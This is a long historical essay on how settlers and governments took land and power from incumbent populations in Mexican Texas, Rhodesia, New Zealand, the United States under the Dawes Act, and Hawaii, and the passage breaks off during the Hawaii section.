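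In September 1829 President Vicente Guerrero abolished slavery throughout Mexico. Lester Bugbee's *Slavery in Early Texas* traces the decree to the politician José María Tornel, who hoped abolition would put up "a barrier between Mexico and the United States". But Ramón Múzquiz, the chief official at Béxar, took Austin's advice and declined to publish the decree, according to the older history *Mexico Takes Order with the Texans*. Guerrero exempted Texas before the end of the year. Local officials wanted the colony to prosper and feared a revolt, so the federal government could not rely on them to enforce its terms either.

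### Mier y Terán's warning and the ban of 1830

In November 1827 General Manuel de Mier y Terán left Mexico City to survey the border with the United States. According to the East Texas Historical Association's *Mier y Terán Issues a Report* (2024), his more important task was to find out how many Americans were in Texas and what they thought of the government. In April 1828 he reached San Felipe, the main town of Austin's colony. It had about 200 inhabitants, ten of them Mexican, and more than 2,000 colonists lived on the land around it. McKeehan, in *Manuel de Mier y Terán*, quotes the expedition's diarist, Sánchez, who predicted that Mexico would lose Texas to a revolt that began in this colony.

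Mier y Terán wrote to the president that the colonists "travel with their political constitution in their pockets", demanding the rights and offices it promised. In 1829, by then the region's military commander, he told the minister of war how he thought the United States acquired territory. "Instead of armies, battles, or invasions", it used steps that individually looked slow or even absurd. In his account, writers asserted a far-fetched historical claim, and adventurers and empresarios moved into thinly settled land while insisting that their presence had nothing to do with the border. Their interests then complicated local government, complaints turned into threats, and diplomats opened negotiations. He warned that Texas had reached that point.

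His letter is an early description of displacement without direct violence, but he probably overestimated how much of it was planned. The United States offered to buy Texas in 1827 and 1829, but most colonists came for cheap land or to escape debts at home, and nobody has shown that Washington directed them.

Mier y Terán proposed new garrisons, more coastal trade with Mexican ports, and subsidies for Mexican, Swiss and German colonists who would balance the Americans. McKeehan notes that he did not recommend a ban on American immigration, but Lucas Alamán, the foreign minister, pushed one through Congress in the Law of April 6, 1830. Article 11 forbade citizens of neighbouring countries to settle in the Mexican states next to their own, a ban that the exception in the 1824 law allowed. It also suspended contracts that empresarios had not completed. Other provisions banned the import of more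 slaves and offered Mexican families free transport, a year's support and the best farmland.

On 1 June 1830 Austin predicted in a letter to his cousin Henry Austin that the law would be "a dead letter" in his colony. He soon won exemptions for his own contracts and for those of his neighbour Green DeWitt. Mier y Terán built a ring of forts around the colonies, with 350 men at Nacogdoches and 150 at Anahuac on Galveston Bay. The government underfunded both the forts and the new colonists who were supposed to balance the Americans, and few of those colonists arrived apart from some Irish families. Americans without contracts kept crossing the border. Mirabeau Lamar, later president of independent Texas, recorded Austin's remark that the law kept out respectable people while disreputable people came anyway (*The Papers of Mirabeau Buonaparte Lamar, Volume I*).

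In June 1832 colonists attacked the post at Velasco, and most of the garrisons soon left Texas to fight in a civil war further south. On 2 July Mier y Terán wrote to Alamán asking what would become of Texas, and the next day he killed himself. In November 1833 Congress repealed Article 11, effective six months later.

### Almonte's count

In January 1834 the Mexican government sent Colonel Juan Almonte to inspect Texas. McKeehan prints the private instructions to Almonte in *Juan Almonte's Report on Texas*. He was to find out which settlements could resist "if the affair must be settled by force", and to delay in the meantime. If the colonists claimed to have enough people to form their own state, he was to reply that he had orders to check, and then take as long as he prudently could to count them.

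| Department | Settled population, 1834 | Of whom enslaved | Main groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Béxar | 4,000 | none | 3,400 Mexicans, 600 in an Irish colony |
| Brazos (including Austin's colony) | 8,000 | about 1,000 | American colonists |
| Nacogdoches | 9,000 | about 1,000 | American colonists, some Mexicans |
| All Texas | 21,000 | about 2,000 | |

Mexicans in Béxar made up only 16 per cent of this population, and their number was barely half what it had been in 1806, before the wars of independence. The true share was probably lower. William Kennedy, the British consular official who published a summary of the report in 1841, thought Almonte had undercounted the colonists and that there were about 30,000. Sons of DeWitt Colony Texas puts Mexicans at no more than 12 per cent.

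Almonte also estimated that 15,300 Native people lived in Texas. If his figures were right, American colonists were at most 15,000 of the 36,300 people there. They were therefore a majority only of the population that held land titles and voted in town elections, which excluded most of the people they had come to displace.

Americans already outnumbered Mexicans in Texas when Mexico banned further American immigration in 1830, so even a fully enforced ban would have left the colonists in the majority. The ban also gave them a grievance that they shared with Stephen F. Austin, who until then had been Mexico's most useful ally in Texas.

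### Revolt and annexation

Although the colonists already had the numbers to rebel, in 1833 they asked for Texas to become a separate state within Mexico. Officials arrested Austin for urging Béxar to organise one without waiting for permission. In 1834 Almonte reported that most farmers opposed independence because they could not afford a government of their own.

President Antonio López de Santa Anna then dismantled the federal constitution that the colonists had sworn loyalty to and concentrated power in the capital. The state of Zacatecas, which had few foreign colonists, resisted, and Santa Anna's army crushed it in May 1835. Fighting began in Texas in October, when colonists at Gonzales refused to hand back a cannon. By December they and their Mexican Texan allies had driven the army out of Béxar.

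A convention declared Texas independent on 2 March 1836. Francisco Ruiz, a native of Béxar who had built one of Mier y Terán's forts, signed the declaration. Santa Anna's troops killed the defenders of the Alamo, a former mission in Béxar, and shot several hundred prisoners at Goliad. The Texan army defeated Santa Anna at San Jacinto on 21 April and captured him the next day.

The comparison with Zacatecas suggests that the colonists' numbers affected the outcome of the revolt more than they helped cause it. People in both places objected to losing self-government, but Texas was much further from the capital, and its settlers could call on volunteers, weapons and credit from the United States.

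The new republic's constitution protected slavery and denied citizenship to people of African descent and to Native people. In 1839 the republic's army drove the Cherokee out of east Texas, although Mexico had let them settle there. Many Mexican Texans also lost their land after independence, through threats and fraud as well as sales. The United States annexed Texas in December 1845, and war with Mexico followed within months. When the war ended in 1848, Mexico had lost about half its territory, including Texas. The 1850 census counted about 212,000 people in Texas, of whom 58,000 were enslaved.

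By 1835, colonists had taken over much of Texas, mainly through land grants, illegal immigration and officials' reluctance to enforce the rules, though they also fought Native peoples for the land. They had to fight a war to turn their local majority into sovereignty, and a second war forced Mexico to accept the result.

### The line of 1763

Settlers can also escape control by moving to land that their government has closed. The British proclamation of 1763 stopped private purchases of Native land and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Britain had just defeated France, and Native nations around the Great Lakes were fighting the British over their treatment. Spectre's *How Settler Colonies Fail* (2025), a review of the political scientist Lachlan McNamee's *Settling for Less*, describes the line as a way to save on military spending. Speculators such as George Washington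 expected it to be temporary. Squatters crossed it, soldiers burned some of their cabins, and the squatters came back. In 1768 British officials bought large areas beyond the line from the Iroquois and the Cherokee, which moved it west.

After independence, American leaders found the settlers just as hard to restrain. In 1783 Congress also forbade settlement on Native land without congressional consent, but squatters moved into the Ohio valley and drew the United States into a long and expensive war with the nations who lived there. China's Qing dynasty had similar trouble in Taiwan, where it redrew the boundary between Han settlers and the island's Native peoples four times between 1750 and 1790.

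McNamee calls the usual outcome "strategic fatalism". A government that cannot hold settlers back accepts what they have taken, because it fears that they will otherwise start a war it has to fight or found their own state. The government's good intentions did little to protect people whose land lay beyond the settlement line when there were no soldiers to enforce them.

### Rhodesia

In 1890 Cecil Rhodes, a mining magnate and politician, sent an armed column of settlers into what is now Zimbabwe on the basis of a mining concession. His chartered company conquered the Ndebele kingdom three years later and moved many of the survivors into reserves. Spectre cites this as another case of strategic fatalism, because the British government was alarmed at first and then accepted it. In 1923 Britain gave the settlers self-government. It kept the power to block laws that discriminated against Africans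 but never formally used it, even when a 1930 law set aside about half the country for whites, who were then about 5% of the population.

That share was about the same in 1965, when some 220,000 whites lived among more than four million Africans. Voters had to meet tests of income, property or education that excluded nearly all Africans. Britain was by then giving its African colonies independence under majority rule, and it refused to grant Rhodesia independence without progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's government declared independence without Britain's consent. Britain ruled out force and relied on economic sanctions, which South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique helped Smith to evade.

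Smith's government knew it needed more whites. A Rhodesian advertisement in *Newsweek* in 1970 urged Americans to "Move now, before the rush." But the African population was growing by about 3 per cent a year, or more than 120,000 people. Even in good years Rhodesia gained only about 10,000 whites from migration, less than a tenth of the African increase, because many arrivals soon moved on.

African nationalist guerrillas fought the government from the 1960s, and after Mozambique became independent in 1975 they could cross its long border with Rhodesia. South Africa then pressed Smith to reach a settlement. By the late 1970s more whites were leaving than arriving, and the war had killed at least 20,000 people, most of them African. A British governor briefly took charge under an agreement reached in London in December 1979. Robert Mugabe's party won the election that followed, and the country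 became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980.

Settlers in Texas outnumbered Mexicans by about five to one, while whites in Rhodesia were outnumbered by nearly twenty to one, yet both groups broke away from their sponsors. Settlers can therefore escape a sponsor's control whether or not they are a majority, but they need a local army, a working administration and a sponsor that is unwilling or unable to fight.

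Once the settlers had broken away, their numbers helped determine whether they kept power. Texans could hold elections among the people they counted as citizens and still be sure of governing, whereas Smith's government survived only as long as it kept most adults from voting and could pay for the war that this caused. Outside support also mattered, and two cases are too few to separate its effect from that of numbers. The United States was eager for Texas, while Rhodesia's neighbours either turned against it or tired of supporting it. In Hawaii, a small settler minority overthrew the queen in 1893 and kept power because the United States annexed the islands.

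### Why states start colonising and why they stop

McNamee tries to explain both decisions with one theory, which treats settlers, their government and the Indigenous population as having separate interests. In his account, governments usually prefer to extract a region's resources as cheaply as possible, and settlers raise the cost by provoking conflict. Governments pay to colonise when a rival state or a rebellion threatens a border region. Officials cannot tell which residents are loyal, so they bring in members of their own ethnic group, whom they assume to be loyal.

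Mexico could not follow this advice. It wanted Mexican settlers in Texas and offered them generous terms in 1830, but few accepted. Four years later, Almonte was still urging retired officers to go. He attributed the reluctance to the danger of raids and to the empty country on the way north, where travellers had to carry their own food and, in summer, water. If a government cannot persuade its own people to move, it may invite foreigners, but it then loses the assurance of loyalty that made settlement useful.

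McNamee argues that this shortage of willing settlers worsens as countries become richer. People who can earn more in a city will not farm a poor frontier unless the government pays them more and more, and the children of those who did go tend to leave. He compares two attempts to settle the island of New Guinea. Australia ran the eastern half, and a 1953 study for its government estimated that attracting each white settler would cost about £50,000, or roughly $1 million today. Australia failed to attract enough settlers and later supported independence for Papua New Guinea. Indonesia moved about 300,000 people, mainly Javanese, into the western half for about $5,000 a family. The two figures use different units and years, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap.

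McNamee compares many countries and finds that large-scale settler migration becomes rare once national income passes about $6,000 per person. This does not prove that income is the cause, since many countries became rich in the same decades in which conquest lost its legal standing. McNamee replies that democracies and liberal states have treated rebellious minorities no better than other states have. He also applies the theory to Xinjiang, where Han migration slowed as eastern China's cities grew. Israel's settlements in the West Bank look like an exception, which he explains by their being close enough to Israeli cities for settlers to commute. The settlements in Gaza were further away and never had more than 10,000 residents, and Israel withdrew them in 2005.

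Reviewers have objected that the people whom settlers displace play too small a part in McNamee's theory. Choquette (2023) warns in *Le colonialisme vu d'Asie* that the theory may obscure Indigenous claims in northern countries. In Spectre, Richard Solomon complains that McNamee treats resistance only as something that raises the government's costs and does not ask what Indigenous people do or why. Rhodesia supports Solomon's objection. White Rhodesians had farms, servants and incomes that many of them could not have matched in Britain, but a guerrilla war still drove them out.

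## Losing land through formally voluntary sales: New Zealand and the United States, 1862 to 1934

Governments can recognise that the incumbents own their land and still arrange for them to lose it through sales. New Zealand began to do this in 1862 and the United States in 1887. Both governments put communally held land into the names of individuals, who could sell it. The American policy, called allotment, divided a community's shared land into private parcels, which governments and creditors could also tax or seize. Māori owned more than 60 million acres in 1800 and about 7 million in 1911. American Indian landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

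### How one sale can break up a shared holding

Suppose 500 people hold a block of land together, and by custom none of them can sell it alone. An outsider who wants the land has to persuade nearly all of them, so a small group can block the sale. Banner (2000), in *Conquest by Contract*, describes how New Zealand removed that protection. The process starts when one member asks a court to register the title. The others have to take part, because the court will settle everyone's rights and anyone who stays away may lose theirs. They need a survey and usually a lawyer, and since they have little money, they borrow against the land.

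The court then names individuals as the owners. Each of them can lease, mortgage or sell a share without asking the rest, and among 500 people at least one probably has debts to pay. If that person leases a share to a settler, the settler can graze cattle on the whole block, because English property law lets each co-owner use all of it. The other 499 have the same right, but they have no cattle and no money to buy any, and they can't legally drive the settler off. They can either put up with the cattle and receive nothing, or sell.

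An owner who expects relatives to sell has a reason to sell too, so the settler may eventually buy every share, even though 499 people wanted to keep the land. A land tax speeds this up, because owners must pay it each year even if their shares earn nothing.

### The Native Land Court

The Crown had the sole right to buy Māori land until 1862, by which time it had bought about two-thirds of New Zealand, including nearly all of the South Island (Boast 2017, *Māori Land and Land Tenure in New Zealand*). In the 1850s many North Island tribes agreed to stop selling and put their land under a Māori king, who could forbid sales. Alliances of sellers often collapse because a member who leaves can get a high price. Banner argues that this one held because the government was the only buyer and would not pay more, so members gained little by leaving. In 1860 a disputed Crown purchase at Waitara, on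 the west coast, led to war.

The Native Lands Act of 1862 let private buyers deal directly with Māori who had certificates of title. Panels of local chiefs with a European chairman were to decide who owned what, but the war kept the Act largely out of use. An Act of 1865 set up a more formal Native Land Court, in which Māori assessors assisted European judges. Parliament had no Māori members when it passed either law. A single person could now bring a tribe's land before the court. Banner writes that the 1865 change let a minority force a sale, where previously a minority could prevent one.

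The 1865 Act allowed no more than ten owners on a certificate, except that the court could grant title to a tribe for blocks of over 5,000 acres. *He Kura Whenua ka Rokohanga* (2016), a report by the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, found no block where the court did so. The judges instead made ten or fewer people the absolute owners, with no legal duty to anyone else. Many communities had put forward their chiefs on the understanding that they would act as trustees. Some chiefs sold the land anyway, often to pay debts they had taken on for the tribe.

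In Hawke's Bay, on the east coast, 250 people received 569,000 acres that had belonged to nearly 4,000. Chiefs there traded their interests in the land for building materials, fencing wire, brandy and suits, according to *Te tango whenua* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. In 1867 Parliament told the court it could also record the other owners. The chief judge, Francis Fenton, was reluctant because he thought the law was meant to end communal ownership. By 1870 only 84 of the court's 1,769 certificates noted that a block had more than ten owners.

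In 1873 Parliament dropped the ten-owner rule and required the court to list every owner. Each owner now had an undivided share, meaning a fraction of the whole block rather than a particular piece of it. The Act also required all the owners to consent to a sale, but a majority could have the block partitioned, so buyers collected shares one at a time until they had enough to force a partition. From 1882 a single owner could demand one. The law gave the tribe no body that could make binding decisions about the land, and the Tribunal concluded that owners could do almost nothing with their shares except sell them.

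Māori paid nearly all the costs of this system. Surveyors had to cut boundary lines four feet wide through forest or scrub, and they charged Māori more because most could not pay until they had sold land. The court charged each party £1 a day for hearings, including those who came only to object. It usually sat in European towns, often for months and with no timetable, so families lived on credit while they waited. A land buyer recalled that Māori at one three-month sitting in Hokianga received £13,000 for their land and went home without the money. As late as 1910, John William Harrison applied for land in six blocks in place of unpaid survey costs of £16 to £123 per block, according to notices in the New Zealand Gazette's *Native Land Court Applications*.

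Sellers can often pass such costs on by raising the price. Banner argues that Māori could not, because they had nothing to sell but land and settlers could instead buy cheap land that the government had acquired before 1865.

The government began buying Māori land again in the 1870s. It could shut out private buyers by announcing that it intended to acquire a block. From 1871 to 1884 it paid an average of just over 3 shillings an acre, 53 per cent of what private buyers paid. In some districts officials let shopkeepers supply Māori on credit, took over the debts, and claimed land when the owners could not repay them. These owners could not raise the money by selling to someone else, so the government could set the price.

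In 1860 Māori owned about 80 per cent of the North Island, or roughly 22 million of its 28 million acres. By 1911 they had 7 million acres left. If nearly all of that was in the North Island, their share of the island had fallen to about a quarter. Settlers and the Crown bought about 11 million acres through the court by 1899. The Crown also confiscated a few million acres after the wars of the 1860s but returned some of them. By 1910 Māori had substantial holdings only on the East Coast and in the centre of the island, according to Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939*.

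### The Dawes and Burke Acts

The General Allotment Act of 1887 is usually called the Dawes Act, after Senator Henry Dawes. Many of its supporters thought that private farms would protect Indians from losing more land, while others hoped that allotment would speed up the loss. Heads of families could receive 160 acres, single adults and orphans 80, and other children 40. In 1891 Congress changed this to 80 acres for each person.

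Under the U.S. Congress's *Dawes Act*, each owner received a separate parcel, whereas Māori received shares in a block. The federal government was to hold each parcel in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and the state could not tax it, and then give the owner full title. The government acquired the land that remained after allotment, which it called "surplus" land, and sold much of it to settlers. By 1934 it had allotted 118 of 213 reservations, according to the encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act*.

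In 1902, before the 25 years had ended, Congress let heirs sell parcels they had inherited. The Burke Act of 1906 allowed the Secretary of the Interior to give full title early to anyone he thought "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". *Bureaucratic discretion in policy implementation* explains that in practice this gave much power to local officials known as Indian agents, who managed the trust land and decided whether and when to convert it to full title. From 1917 the Indian Office treated most adults of less than half Indian ancestry as competent, including people who had not applied. It issued about 17,000 titles in the next three years, more than in the previous ten years.

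Full title made the land taxable. Some owners lost their land because they could not pay the tax, and others sold or mortgaged it. In 1927 Congress let the government cancel titles that the owners had not asked for, but this did not help people who had already sold or mortgaged their land.

The Supreme Court removed a major obstacle to surplus-land sales in 1903. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, had sued to stop the sale of shared land on his reservation in what is now Oklahoma. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement giving up such land. Federal negotiators collected signatures in 1892, but the tribes said there were too few and that interpreters had misled them. Congress changed the terms without asking the tribes again and ratified the sale in 1900.

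In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* the Court ruled that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe. It refused to investigate the allegations of fraud and presumed that Congress had acted in good faith. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had left tribes with a right to occupy their land, but *Lone Wolf* made it much harder for them to defend that right against Congress. Congress then sold surplus land on other reservations without the tribes' consent.

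By the late 1920s federal investigators were blaming allotment for much of the poverty on reservations. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment, extended the remaining trusts indefinitely and allowed the government to return unsold surplus land to the tribes. Settlers kept the land they had already bought.

### How 90 million acres left Indian ownership

Individual owners' sales accounted for less than a third of the loss. The biggest part was surplus land, which HowStuffWorks' *Dawes Act* puts at 60 million acres. By the usual estimate, tribes ceded 38 million of these acres and the government opened the other 22 million to settlement.

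| Route of loss, 1887–1934 | Acres | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus land that tribes ceded to the government | about 38 million | 42% |
| Surplus land that the government opened to settlement | about 22 million | 24% |
| Parcels that owners or heirs sold or lost after allotment | about 27 million | 30% |
| Gap between the estimates | about 3 million | 3% |

The gap probably comes from different counts of the land that remained. The encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the remaining land at 52 million acres in 1934, which would make the total loss 86 million acres.

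The 27 million acres were about two-thirds of all the land the government had allotted. This figure includes land that owners lost to tax collectors and lenders, so they willingly sold less than that. Tribes formally agreed to many of the cessions, but officials often told them that Congress would act whatever they decided, and after 1903 that was plainly true. Most of the lost land never belonged to a private Indian owner, although the Dawes Act is famous for turning Indians into private owners who then sold their land.

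### Parcels with hundreds of owners

When an owner of land still held in trust died without a will, the parcel passed to the heirs under state law, usually in equal shares. The trust made it hard for them to sell or divide the land, so the number of owners kept growing.

If the owner of a 160-acre parcel has four children, and each descendant also has four, each child inherits a quarter share, equivalent to 40 acres. The 16 grandchildren each own the equivalent of 10 acres, and the 64 great-grandchildren 2.5 acres. The next generation has 256 owners with the equivalent of five-eighths of an acre each, but none has a separate plot. If a rancher rents the whole parcel for $3,200 a year, each owner receives $12.50, and someone has to keep track of all 256 people.

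Some real cases were much worse. In 1987 the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse Reservation, in the Dakotas, with 439 owners. The tract brought in $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government estimated that administering it cost $17,560 a year. Congress had tried to transfer the smallest shares to the tribes when the owners died, but the Court struck down the law because the law provided no compensation. Since a reform in 2004, a share of less than 5 per cent generally passes to a single heir if the owner leaves no will.

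New Zealand has the same problem because Fenton ruled in 1867 that all of an owner's children should inherit equally. According to Boast, most Māori now own tiny shares in many blocks, some of which have no monetary value. Partition also cut blocks off from roads. The Waitangi Tribunal (2024) found that owners have no legal or physical access to more than 70 per cent of the remaining Māori land in the Taihape district, in the centre of the North Island.

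In the United States the government also collected the rent on trust land and paid it out to the owners. Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders, because the Interior Department could not show how much it had collected for them or paid out. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was for buying small shares of land from willing sellers and transferring them to tribes. By the time it closed in 2022, this programme had spent about $1.7 billion and acquired the equivalent of nearly 3 million acres.

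### Effects on health and income

To estimate how allotment affected mortality, Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, used the 1900 and 1910 censuses, which asked women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. They compared women who were young when the government allotted their land with women who were older, and so had spent less of their lives under the policy. Allotment raised the child mortality ratio by a little over 15 per cent, according to SIEPR's *Fatal Trade-Off*, a Stanford University summary of the study. The true effect may be larger, because mothers who had died were missing from the census, and their children probably fared worse.

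The same team also compared tribes whose land the government allotted at different times, using changes between the two censuses in the number of people born in the same years. They estimate that allotment and the accompanying assimilation policies raised mortality across children and adults by between nearly 20 per cent and a third, which implies that life expectancy at birth fell by about 20 per cent.

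That is a very large effect, but land loss may not have caused all of the deaths. Officials did not choose at random which reservations to allot first, so the tribes may have differed in other ways. Allotment also came with other policies, including boarding schools. In *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2006), Hacker and Haines found little agreement among scholars about whether federal assimilation policy helped or hurt the population's recovery. The newer study is strong evidence that the policy did harm, at least up to 1910.

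Indian farming declined under allotment, according to the book extract in Perlego's *Dawes Act*, although supporters had promised that the policy would turn Indians into farmers. Most parcels were unsuitable for crops, and the government often spent no more than $10 a person each year on equipment, according to the reference article *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. Miller and colleagues report that by 1934 nearly two-thirds of American Indians had no land or too little to live on.

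Studies of land use seem to suggest the opposite. In 1992 the economists Terry Anderson and Dean Lueck found that farm output per acre across reservations was 30 to 40 per cent lower on individual trust land than on land with full title, and 85 to 90 per cent lower on tribal trust land. Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Bryan Leonard, in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, also found that owners used land with full title more intensively.

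These results suggest that split ownership and restrictions on sale make land less productive. They don't show that full title made Indian families richer, because much of the land with full title now belongs to other people. Settlers also tended to buy the best land, which accounts for part of the gap in output.

### When a voluntary sale is not free

Banner argues that the purchase of New Zealand fell somewhere between conquest and free contract. In his view, every market depends on laws about who may buy, who may sell and who pays the costs, so there is no natural market for governments to interfere with. Britain's military strength let settlers write those laws, and they wrote them in ways that lowered the price of Māori land. Banner thinks Māori would have ended the century much poorer even if every buyer had been honest and every seller prudent. He accepts that nobody can measure how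 much of the loss came from these rules and how much from fraud, because there was no neutral market for comparison.

The opposing view is that individual title gave Māori real choices. In *The Native Land Laws*, evidence he prepared as a historian for the Crown in a Tribunal case, Carpenter (2019) points out that Māori who gave up land usually received something for it, such as a price, rent or a loan. Secure titles helped some Māori become landlords, sheep farmers and dairy farmers, and in Taihape many chose to divide their land among families. Carpenter also argues that shareholder companies were still uncommon in Britain in the 1860s, which makes it less surprising that Parliament did not give tribes a corporate form of ownership. But he concedes that the new Māori economies often failed, and that Māori had less say over the form of title than over what to do with it.

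Other evidence supports this view. Private buyers paid nearly twice as much as the government, so ending the Crown's monopoly helped Māori who wanted to sell. Some did, and in 1880 a local magistrate reported that Māori opinion was divided. In the United States, reformers had argued for private title partly because Congress could take land that a tribe held in common, and *Lone Wolf* showed how easily it could do so.

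The two sides partly disagree about whose choice matters. Allowing individuals to sell their shares gave them a choice but took away the community's power to refuse. A sale is more fully free if the owner can refuse and still keep the land in use, the owner can find another buyer, and the sale does not bind people who never agreed. The first Māori owner to lease a share to a settler may have met the first two conditions, but the other 499 owners could not keep using their land in peace. An owner who owed money to the government when it was also the only permitted buyer met neither of those two conditions.

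Whether officials intended this is also disputed. Māori claimants from the Taihape area say in the Mōkai Pātea Claims' *Generic Closing Submissions* (2021) that the Crown set up the court to move land to settlers and break up the tribes. Carpenter thinks lawmakers mainly wanted secure, transferable titles, and Boast places the laws in a wider nineteenth-century movement towards private property. The Waitangi Tribunal notes that historians disagree, but says the effect was clear within ten years. Fenton, at least, understood what the court was doing, and wrote in 1871 that no one could "transfer the entire land of a country from one race to another" without causing suffering. Parliament kept the system for decades after that.

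The evidence favours Banner, mainly because communities that could refuse together often did. The Māori king's alliance nearly stopped sales until Parliament changed the law. In 1874 Māori petitioned Parliament, with 5,500 signatures, to repeal the previous year's Act. In Minnesota the Red Lake Ojibwe gave up a large area under federal pressure but refused to let the government allot the rest, and they still own it in common. The government allotted the nearby White Earth Reservation, and the tribe and its members now own only about a tenth of it. White Earth had better farmland and valuable pine, so buyers would have pressed harder for it anyway. But common ownership meant that a buyer at Red Lake could not start with one owner who was in debt.

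## Imported labour that changed the political balance: Hawaii, Fiji and Malaya

In New Zealand and the United States, settler-controlled governments wrote the laws under which incumbents lost their land. In Hawaii, the king and chiefs divided the land into private property while the kingdom was still independent. Its government then helped sugar planters, most of them American or of American descent, to bring in workers from Asia. Few of those workers ever had a vote, but their labour gave the planters wealth that helped bring down the monarchy. Employers also brought workers into Fiji and Malaya under British rule, and those workers or their descendants later gained the vote.

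### Hawaii divides its land

Under Hawaii's traditional system, the ruling chief controlled all the land. He granted parts of it temporarily to lesser chiefs, and commoners worked it and owed those chiefs labour and produce. In 1848 King Kamehameha III and the chiefs began to replace this system with private ownership, in a division known as the Great Māhele. The government and the chiefs each ended up with about 1.5 million acres and the king with about 900,000, according to La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii*. Commoners received less than 40,000 acres, or about 1 per cent of the land. They had to file a claim, produce witnesses and pay for a survey, and many never did.

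Historians disagree about why the king divided the land. Lilikalā Kameʻeleihiwa traces the division to a king's traditional duty to redistribute land, while La Croix and James Roumasset point to the rising value of land for growing sugar. The king also feared conquest, because a British naval officer had seized the islands in 1843 and held them for five months. His council hoped that a foreign conqueror would at least respect private titles.

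In 1850 the legislature let foreigners own land outright. By the end of the century most commoners and chiefs had sold or lost their land, and foreigners and large estates owned most of what the government did not. The kingdom's own institutions adopted both measures without the use of force, although foreigners in the king's cabinet had pressed for them.

### Contract workers and the sugar treaty

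A separate law of 1850 governed labour contracts. A worker agreed to serve for a fixed wage, usually for three to five years, and the authorities could arrest anyone who left early and return him to his employer. Econlib's *Hawaii*, a reprinted tariff history from the early twentieth century, quotes an agent of the US Department of Labor who thought this arrangement had "all the advantages of slavery without its disadvantages".

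The same history says, in the racist language of its time, that planters imported workers because Native Hawaiians would not do hard labour. But MacLennan (1997) describes mid-nineteenth-century plantations that relied on Native workers. Those workers were becoming scarce because measles, influenza and whooping cough killed many Native Hawaiians and venereal disease lowered the birth rate.

The Hawaiian kingdom itself paid to bring in labourers. Tin-Yuke Char found that in the two years to 1876 it spent $3,850 on passages for 154 Chinese workers and advanced $5,000 to a firm of rice planters that had 210 more on the way. It hoped to rebuild a shrinking population as well as supply the planters with workers, and in 1881 King Kalākaua asked the Japanese emperor for immigrants. According to Civil Beat's *Prince Kuhio and King Sugar* (2023), the monarchs halted further Chinese arrivals in 1855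 and again in 1882 because so many unmarried men were competing for so few women. The number of plantation workers still doubled in the ten years after the second halt.

The planters depended on selling to the United States, which taxed imported sugar. In 1874 sugar interests helped Kalākaua win the throne in an election by the legislature. When supporters of his rival, Queen Emma, rioted, American and British sailors landed to restore order. Kalākaua then obtained a treaty that let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free from 1876. Exports rose from 21 million pounds that year to 224.5 million in 1890, and plantation employment rose from 3,921 in 1872 to 20,536 in 1892.

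| Year | Total population | Native Hawaiians, full and part | Native share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 73,137 | 71,019 | 97% |
| 1872 | 56,897 | 51,531 | 91% |
| 1890 | 89,990 | 40,622 | 45% |
| 1896 | 109,020 | about 39,000 | 36% |
| 1900 | 154,001 | 39,656 | 26% |

Disease and immigration both contributed to this fall. If the Native population had stayed at its 1853 level while the same number of other people arrived, Native Hawaiians would still have made up about half of the population in 1896. Most of the newcomers were Chinese or Japanese. Americans, Britons and Germans together made up well under a tenth of the population.

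### The constitution of 1887

The shift in political power had followed the kingdom's laws until 6 July 1887, when a small group of white residents made King Kalākaua sign a new constitution. University of Hawaii at Manoa's *July 6, 1887* quotes the historian Jon Osorio, who says that they "forced his signature". The group was backed by the Honolulu Rifles, a volunteer militia that had taken control of the city and arrested the prime minister. The king had asked the foreign diplomats for help, but they advised him to give in. Two of the group's leaders later denied making threats, but Hawaiians called the document the Bayonet Constitution, and the legislature never ratified it.

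The new constitution took most powers from the king and gave them to a cabinet that only the legislature could dismiss. It also changed who could vote:

- Voters for the upper house, the Nobles, needed $3,000 in taxable property or an income of $600 a year. This excluded an estimated two-thirds of Native Hawaiian voters.
- Men of Asian descent lost the vote, including those who had become subjects of the kingdom.
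- American and European men could vote after a year's residence and an oath to support the constitution, without giving up their own citizenship.

Native Hawaiians were still a majority of the voters for the lower house, which had no property test. But there were now as many Nobles as representatives, so wealthy voters could block whatever the lower house wanted. James Blount, whom President Grover Cleveland sent to investigate in 1893, wrote that giving foreigners the vote was meant "to neutralize further the native voting strength". He also reported that two-thirds of the Americans and Europeans who voted on this oath had never become naturalised. Portuguese plantation workers counted as Europeans, so some imported labourers gained a vote.

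The United States gained from the change within months. It had demanded the use of Pearl Harbor as a condition of renewing the sugar treaty, and Kalākaua had refused. He signed the renewal in October, after an election under the new rules produced a pro-American government.

The restrictions did not fully secure the planters' position. In the 1890 election, many white workers in Honolulu who earned enough to vote for the Nobles in the legislature stopped supporting the reformers, as the men behind the 1887 constitution called themselves. The election produced a majority in favour of a new constitution.

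### Overthrow and annexation

The US Congress then took away the planters' advantage. From 1891 a new tariff let in all foreign raw sugar duty-free and paid American growers, but not Hawaiian ones, two cents a pound. The value of Hawaii's exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892. La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade and the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom*, argue that the treaty had steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. Planters had built mills and irrigation that were profitable only with access to the American market, so the United States could demand more each time the terms came up for negotiation.

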